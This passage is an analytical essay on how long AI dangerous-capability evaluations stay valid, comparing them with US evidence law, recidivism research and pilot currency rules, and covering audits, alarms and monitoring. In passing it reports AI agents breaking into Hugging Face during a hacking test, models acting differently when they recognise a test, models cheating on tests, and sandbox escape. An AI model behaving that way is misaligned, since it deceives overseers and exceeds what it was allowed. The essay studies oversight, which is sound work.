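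Under the proposal, auditors would check most often what changes fastest. They would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor the model's behaviour and settings automatically. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that assurance about governance lasts longest. They judge that assurance about models goes out of date fastest, as jailbreaks and prompting strategies improve, and is among the most expensive to renew.

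*Frontier AI Auditing* gives rough costs for four levels of assurance, with very high uncertainty:

| Level | Rough cost | What auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement | Largely take the company's statements at face value |
| 2 | $1 million or more per engagement | Gather direct evidence over months and check that the deployed model is the one they examined |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Monitor continuously, with full access to information |
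| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Aim to detect even determined deception quickly |

If a company released a major model every 110 days, the interval that Gomez and colleagues cite, giving each one a first-level audit would cost about $1 million to $2 million a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but auditors at this level cannot detect capabilities that appear only with sophisticated elicitation, the ones most likely to undermine an old negative result. A second-level audit takes months and might finish as the next model came out. The third level would suit a released model best, but the proposal describes that level as very difficult today and the fourth as infeasible.

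There is also no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new certification, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges. It advises auditors not to set the threshold too low, because a certificate could then lapse after every minor update and customers might stop paying attention.

### Alarms and the duty to respond

A dynamic safety case can produce many false alarms. If a developer watches ten unrelated indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, there will be at least one false alarm in 40% of months. Staff may then start to ignore the alarms or raise the thresholds until the alarms stop. The developer can reduce the problem by repeating a test before restricting the model, provided the repeat has a deadline.

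Missed alarms are harder to notice. Ratiu and colleagues suggest a second set of indicators to monitor the first, which would record each loss that occurred without any earlier indicator having crossed its threshold. The Hugging Face breach may be one such case. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

An alarm is also of little use if nobody is required to act on it. After a bad reading, a car manufacturer can lower the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole fleet off the road. An AI developer can respond in similar ways, for example by shortening sessions, serving fewer customers or withdrawing the model. Ratiu and colleagues warn that even a planned response may come too late.

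Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes that companies commit in their safety policies to preparing safety cases at set points in development and deployment, and to choosing safeguards based on each case's findings and how much confidence the case deserves. If a claim weakened after release, the company would then have to respond under its policy. This commitment would be stronger than Anthropic's present schedule for Risk Reports, which fixes when the company must publish but not when it must restrict a model. It would also strengthen the monitoring that the EU code requires, since companies choose many of their own trigger points. However, a company could still amend the policy because it is voluntary.

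### Released weights

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model if a re-test finds dangerous capabilities. It also cannot see most use of the model, because people run copies on their own computers. But outside researchers gain the full access that evaluators of closed models have to negotiate. They can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and publish what they find, so evidence about an open model's capabilities may accumulate faster than for a closed one.

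If such a finding overturned the January cyber claim in the earlier example, the developer could not shorten users' sessions, but it could warn likely targets, help software makers fix the flaws the model exploits, and keep the weights of its next model private. These measures take time, and some threats have no quick fix. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to allow for later elicitation gains with a larger safety buffer than it would need for a model it could still restrict.

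## How evaluation results differ from evidence about a person's past conduct

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while most evidence about a person's past conduct concerns what the person tends to do, and time affects the two differently. Judges, employers and criminologists have long had to decide how quickly evidence about a person becomes less informative. A developer whose model has been on sale for three years without a known attack may feel that the model deserves more trust, as a person with an old conviction does after staying out of trouble. The comparison here is inferred from research on AI evaluation and the law on past conduct, which seem to have developed separately, and is not an established finding.

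### Old convictions in US courts

In US federal courts, *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* bars lawyers from using an earlier crime to show that a person has a certain character and therefore probably acted the same way again. A prosecutor can't prove that a man robbed a shop in June by proving that he robbed another in 2019 and is the kind of person who robs shops. The ban applies even if the earlier crime happened last month, so age is not the reason for it.

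The rule does allow past acts as evidence of other things, including knowledge, opportunity and identity. If a thief opened a rare type of safe that few people know how to open, the prosecutor may be able to show that the defendant had opened one like it before. This is evidence of ability, the closest equivalent in the rule to a capability evaluation.

Congress also made exceptions to Rule 404 in a 1994 crime act, which added Rules 413 to 415 to admit character evidence in certain sexual misconduct cases (Federal Evidence Review, *Advisory Committee Notes*). Rule 404 therefore can't rest on a belief that past conduct never predicts anything. It is better explained by the risk that jurors may give past conduct too much weight, or convict somebody for being a bad person.

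The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 609 Impeachment by Evidence of Conviction of Crime* restricts the use of old convictions to attack a witness's honesty. If more than ten years have passed since the conviction or release, whichever is later, the judge may admit the conviction only if its value as evidence substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. Levine (2024), in *The Missing Endpoint of Rule 609(b)*, notes that this is much harder to satisfy than the usual test, under which a judge excludes evidence only if the unfairness substantially outweighs the value.

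Levine mainly objects that the rule doesn't specify when to stop counting the ten years. Suppose a witness left prison on 1 March 2017, prosecutors filed charges in December 2026, and the witness testifies in May 2027. Ten years have passed if the count stops at the testimony, but not if it stops at the charges. A limit on the age of AI evaluations would have the same gap unless it specified whether to measure their age on the day a company approves a release or on each day it keeps the model on sale.

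### Recent acts and chances to act

Recency matters more when a state wants to confine somebody for what they may do next. Washington State can detain a person indefinitely as a "sexually violent predator" if the person has a qualifying criminal history and a mental condition that makes further sexual violence more likely than not. If the person is not in total confinement when the state applies, *RCW 71.09.020* requires the evidence to include a "recent overt act". The statute defines this, without specifying a number of days, as an act or threat that has caused sexually violent harm, or that would make an objective person who knew the individual's history and mental condition reasonably fear such harm.

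Washington's original 1990 law on detaining sexually violent predators did not require evidence of a recent act. *Washington's Sexually Violent Predator Law* (1992), a law review article, objected that experts would be more likely to make wrong predictions without recent evidence. It added that a person with a single qualifying crime could hardly avoid detention by obeying the law. The state's supreme court later required evidence of a recent act for people living in the community, and the legislature added this requirement to the statute in 1995.

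The court did not extend the requirement to people who had been in prison continuously since their conviction, because they had had no chance to commit such an act. In 1996, the state applied to detain Robin Albrecht, who was in jail after being arrested about a month into his release for breaking its conditions. The state argued that it did not have to prove a recent act because he was in jail on the day it applied. Chambers (2002), writing for the majority in *In re Albrecht*, rejected this argument, holding that dangerousness "must be current" and that the state could have proved a recent act because Albrecht had been free for that month. A dissenting justice thought the breach, an alleged offer of 50 cents to two boys to follow him, was enough.

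An old record can still affect how a court interprets a recent act. *In the Matter of the Detention of John Charles Anderson* (Yu, 2016) upheld the detention of a man whose only qualifying offence dated from 1988, when he was 17. The recent acts were sexual contacts with vulnerable patients in the hospital where he was living voluntarily. He argued that these acts could not count because they were not criminal. The court considered them in light of his history and diagnoses and found enough evidence for the jury's verdict. Although the 1988 offence helped show what the recent acts meant, the state still had to prove them.

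Pennsylvania's Mental Health Procedures Act sets fixed periods for how recent a person's conduct must be. It generally allows emergency treatment of a person as a danger to others only if the person has inflicted or attempted serious bodily harm within the past 30 days and will probably do so again. For court-ordered treatment outside hospital, one route is to show that refusing treatment led to serious violence, threats or attempts at harm within the past 48 months. Time spent in hospital or prison during those months extends the period, so ten months in prison would let the court look back 58 months.

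Rule 609(b) counts its ten years from release for a similar reason. Ten years in prison without a new offense is weak evidence that someone has reformed, because they had little opportunity to offend.

### How a person's risk falls

The best-known estimate of how long a criminal record stays informative comes from Blumstein and Nakamura's *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009). They obtained the records of more than 88,000 people first arrested as adults in New York State in 1980 and traced their later arrests over 27 years. Their main analysis covered about 5,200 of these people, who were first arrested at 16, 18 or 20 for robbery, burglary or aggravated assault.

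For each year t after the first arrest, they calculated

h(t) = (people with a new arrest in year t) / (people with no new arrest before year t)

An employer whose applicant has gone t years without an arrest needs to know h(t), the risk of a new arrest at that point. Any new arrest counted, except for driving under the influence. The study then compared h(t) with the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age. The table shows how many years without an arrest it took for the two curves to cross.

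| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

At the crossing point, the yearly risk was still about 10%. The benchmark is that high partly because the general population includes people with many arrests. The benchmark also counts arrests instead of people, and someone with three arrests in a year counts three times, so the crossing comes sooner.

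Comparing people who have a record with people who have never been arrested is a stricter test. The yearly risk for people with no arrests was below 3% even at age 16. The risk for people with a record came close to this level but was still above it after more than 20 years. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore calculated how long an employer would have to wait if it could accept a yearly risk up to five percentage points higher than that of people with no arrests. Using the upper end of the confidence interval, the wait for people first arrested at 18 was 4.8 years after a property crime and 8.0 years after a violent one. Five points is a generous allowance, since it permits more than two and a half times the risk of a person with no arrests.

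Some groups were small, such as the 169 people first arrested at 20 for aggravated assault. The data left out arrests in other states, which other studies estimate happen to roughly 8% to 10% of released prisoners, so the true waiting times are probably longer. Blumstein and Nakamura expected longer times for people with convictions than for people with arrests alone. Everyone in the sample was at their first adult arrest, so the figures don't apply to people with long records.

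Other data show the same general decline. Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway had already found that, in a group of people born in Philadelphia, the risk for those with a record moved towards the risk for those without one. In Essex County, New Jersey, researchers followed 962 people convicted of felonies in 1976 and 1977. Of those who stayed out of trouble for ten years, only 3.3% were convicted again in the next ten.

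Blumstein and Nakamura planned to repeat their analysis in other states and with people first arrested in 1985, 1990 and 1995. They submitted a longer report, *Potential of Redemption in Criminal Background Checks* (2010), to the US Department of Justice. *Potential for Redemption in Employment*, published by the National Institute of Justice in 2011, summarised their view that an employer should stop treating a record as relevant once the person's risk matches that of the general population. This view doesn't necessarily follow from the 2009 data, because an employer choosing between two applicants may care about the smaller difference in risk between someone with a record and someone without one.

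A person's risk of reoffending falls over time partly because people change. Age, a stable marriage and steady work all predict an end to offending. But the average risk among people who haven't been arrested again would fall even if nobody changed. Imagine 100 people after a first arrest, half with a 30% chance of another arrest each year and half with a 3% chance. Nobody can tell them apart, and their average risk is 16.5%. After five years, only about 8 of the high-risk people and 43 of the low-risk people have had no new arrest, so anyone in this remaining group is probably low-risk, and the group's average risk is 7.4%.

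Even so, past conduct is an imperfect guide to future conduct. US courts also use scoring tools to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Man and machine* (2026), a research review, concludes that these tools have meaningful predictive power, but that the evidence for it is more limited than people sometimes assume.

### What a test measures and what a record measures

Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability try to elicit it until the model succeeds or they have no more methods to try. A criminal record lists what a person chose to do when nobody was testing the limits of their ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A chemist with a clean record who has never made a poison in forty years may still be competent to make one.

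A clean record is therefore not equivalent to a negative evaluation result. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developers should explain whether a test's threshold is "rule-in" or "rule-out". A score beyond a rule-in threshold is evidence that the model has the capability, and a score short of a rule-out threshold is evidence that it lacks it. A conviction for building a working bomb would meet any sensible rule-in threshold for the ability to build one, but a clean record can't rule that ability out, because it doesn't show that the person tried.

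Evaluators can also repeat a test under the same conditions. They can load a saved model, give it a task, and repeat this with 500 more copies, none of which remembers the other attempts. The resulting success rate describes that particular model, although only on the tasks in the test. Nobody can return a person to age 18 and offer the same temptation again, so Blumstein and Nakamura had to estimate risk from groups. Their figure for robbery at 18 describes the experience of 382 people and does not measure any one person's risk.

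An old dispute about a model is easier to settle if the developer has kept the weights and the tasks, because it can run the test again. If someone in 2028 doubts a negative result from 2026, the developer can use the 2026 tools to check the original result, then the 2028 tools to see what they add. A parole board that wants to know whether it misjudged a prisoner two years ago can only look at what the prisoner has done since.

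### Punishment and second chances

The law limits the use of old convictions for moral as well as statistical reasons. Someone who has served a sentence has already been punished, and a permanent record prolongs the punishment. After a set period, the UK's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 treats certain crimes as though they had never happened, and the person need not mention them to an employer. US states can seal records or issue certificates of rehabilitation.

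A limit on old evidence can also encourage people to obey the law, because those who do can eventually have their past offenses disregarded. The 1992 critique of Washington's law relied on this point. Requiring evaluators to disregard a model's test results after ten years would have no such effect, because frozen weights don't change in response to incentives. The model also hasn't served a sentence that the old result would unfairly extend.

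An unwelcome evaluation result can cost the developer money and deprive its customers of a useful product. But the developer can respond with safeguards, restricted access or a better test, and can argue that the benefits justify the remaining risk. None of these responses requires anyone to disregard the result. A person with a conviction often has no equivalent way to respond, which is part of the reason for letting the record expire.

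Mistakes also harm different people. A court that relies on stale evidence about a person may take away an innocent person's freedom, while a developer that relies too long on an old result showing a dangerous capability may apply safeguards the model does not need. A false alarm about a model usually does much less harm, so developers have less reason to discount old evidence of danger.

### What quiet years add

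An old finding that a model has a dangerous ability does not become weaker evidence with age, as an old conviction may, because saved weights keep their abilities. The ability may matter less after ten years if software makers have fixed the flaws it exploited or attackers have better tools. But those changes happen outside the model, and a developer should show that they have happened instead of assuming so from the date.

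An old negative result does not become stronger evidence as time passes. A person's record does, because each year without an offense reflects another choice not to offend and separates low-risk people from high-risk ones. If a year passes and nobody is known to have obtained a dangerous capability from a model, cheaper computation and better software may still have made that capability easier to obtain.

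In the earlier invented example, two years without a known incident lowered a developer's estimate that its model had a dangerous capability from 10% to 8.3%, if nothing else changed. If there is also a 5% chance at the end of each year that a new method makes the capability obtainable, if it wasn't already, the estimate rises to about 17% after those two years. A 1% yearly chance would offset the decrease and leave the estimate at 10%. By contrast, for the imaginary group of 100 people after a first arrest, two clean years would lower the average risk from 16.5% to about 12%.

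Pennsylvania extends its look-back period when a person has spent time in hospital or prison, because that time is weak evidence of how the person behaves when free. Similarly, a year without incidents is weak evidence of what would happen after a general release if the developer offered the model only to 50 vetted companies, or of what would happen without filters if filters blocked every dangerous request. A developer that cites a period without incidents as evidence should count only the time when the relevant attackers had the relevant access.

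### Propensity tests and incidents

Evaluation results differ less from evidence about a person's past conduct when they measure what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a model able to do a task can still fail because a tendency, such as a bias, distorts its decisions. A test of how often a model escapes from a weak sandbox is closer to a criminal record than a test of whether it can escape is.

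Ordinary use is also much better evidence about propensity than about capability, because every task gives the model a chance to misbehave. Suppose monitors check 10,000 ordinary sessions and find no unauthorised action. The true rate is probably below 0.03% (at 95% confidence) if the monitors would have caught every such action, or below 0.06% if they would have caught only half. Either figure is far more informative than a year without a biological attack, but it applies only to sessions like those the monitors checked, so OpenAI could not have used it to foresee that agents would break into Hugging Face during a hacking test.

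A person's past conduct can become a weaker guide to their behaviour as they grow up, marry or tire of crime, but a model with frozen weights has the same tendencies in 2030 as in 2026 if its instructions and settings are the same. Its behaviour changes when people use it differently. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or customer gives a model, to move it along a scale from −3 to +3 for a given tendency. A customer can therefore change a model's behaviour in an afternoon, so an old propensity result is reliable only for instructions and tasks like those in the test.

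Incident reports resemble conduct evidence most closely, since nobody asked for the behaviour and the harm was real. The Anderson case suggests a sensible way to use them. An investigator might put an agent's probe of a server it has no need to contact down to a software bug, but the probe deserves a much closer look if the same weights broke into a company in an earlier incident. The earlier incident gives a reasonable investigator more cause to suspect danger, though it doesn't prove that the probe is dangerous.

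Records of both people and models are incomplete. Blumstein and Nakamura could count arrests but not undetected crimes, and a developer's logs contain only what its monitors noticed. People on parole may behave well because an officer is watching, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Unlike a parole officer, an evaluator can check for this by giving two copies of a model the same task, removing the signs of a test from one copy's version, and comparing the results.

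### Whose record it is

A woman of 50 is legally the same person who committed a crime at 20, however much she has changed. It is less obvious who or what an AI incident should count against, because a developer may replace a model's weights every few months and keep its name.

Evidence about capability applies to the weights that were tested, so a new version needs its own test or a good argument for carrying over the old result. For propensity, it makes sense to also look at how the developer trained the model. If the new version learned from the same rewards that led its predecessor to cheat on tests, the predecessor's record is a reason to check the new version for cheating, even though the two share no weights. The developer shouldn't be able to discard that record by renaming the model.

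Part of the record reflects the company's conduct, because its staff decide how to isolate a test, whether to investigate an alarm and when to tell the public. The comparison with a person works better for the company than for the model, because a company can respond to punishment, replace a careless manager and earn back trust. If it has had no serious lapse for five years while doing the same kinds of dangerous work, that is evidence about its procedures, but not about what its models can do. Fairness also matters when judging a company, since one that has reformed has some claim to have its old failures count for less.

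### Pilots and recent experience

Rules for checking a person's skill are a closer comparison for capability evaluations than rules about crime, because they concern ability. In the US, eCFR's *Recent flight experience* generally requires the pilot in command of an aircraft carrying passengers to have made at least three takeoffs and three landings at the controls within the preceding 90 days. The pilot must have made them in an aircraft of the same category and class, and of the same type if that type requires a separate rating. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made the same number of takeoffs and landings within the same period, in the type of aeroplane they are going to fly.

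Several features of pilot experience requirements would suit AI evaluations. Experience in one type of aircraft doesn't count for another, much as a result for one model version may not apply to the next. Pilots can use a simulator, but only one that a regulator has judged close enough to the real task.

The rules also depend on who could get hurt. A pilot whose 90 days have run out can still fly without passengers, in daylight, to make the missing landings. A pilot using night-vision goggles must have practised with them within the past two months to carry passengers, or within the past four to fly without passengers. Similarly, a developer could accept an older test for a model available only to a few vetted laboratories than for one sold to the public.

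To fly by instruments, as in cloud, a pilot must have completed six instrument approaches and some other exercises within the preceding six months. A pilot who falls short can catch up through practice at first, but one who has fallen short for more than six months must have their skill checked by an examiner, instructor or other authorised person. The AI equivalent might be an inexpensive screening test on a fixed schedule, with a full outside evaluation if the developer lets the schedule lapse for too long.

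But the pilot rule is meant to confirm an ability that everyone wants the pilot to have, and that ability fades without practice. A developer relying on a negative result wants to confirm that an ability is absent, and the ability can become easier to obtain even if the model doesn't change. A better comparison is a student who failed to land an aeroplane last year. Nobody would assume that the student still can't do it, because the student may have had lessons since. With a model, the users may have learned how to obtain the ability since the evaluation.

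The difference also affects how many attempts are needed. Three good landings are decent evidence that a pilot can land, because few people land an aeroplane by luck. If a model fails three attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). An AI evaluation rule that copied the pilots' 90 days and three attempts would be almost useless for showing that a model lacks a capability.

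A pilot taking a flight check wants to pass, so the examiner can assume real effort. A developer, however, may benefit if its model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, and may be tempted to put little work into elicitation. A few routine flights also keep a pilot current, but even millions of routine customer sessions would not keep a negative result current, because customers rarely push a model to the limit of a dangerous skill.

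The pilot rule fits safeguards and evaluators much better than it fits the model. A developer wants its safeguards to block dangerous requests, and they may stop doing so if attackers adapt or an engineer changes a setting. An evaluator's skill at elicitation also fades, since someone who has not used the latest scaffolds for a year will probably get less out of a model than an attacker who has. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for contractors' traffic for 11 months. If the company had been required to send test requests through every channel every 90 days, it would probably have found the fault within three months.
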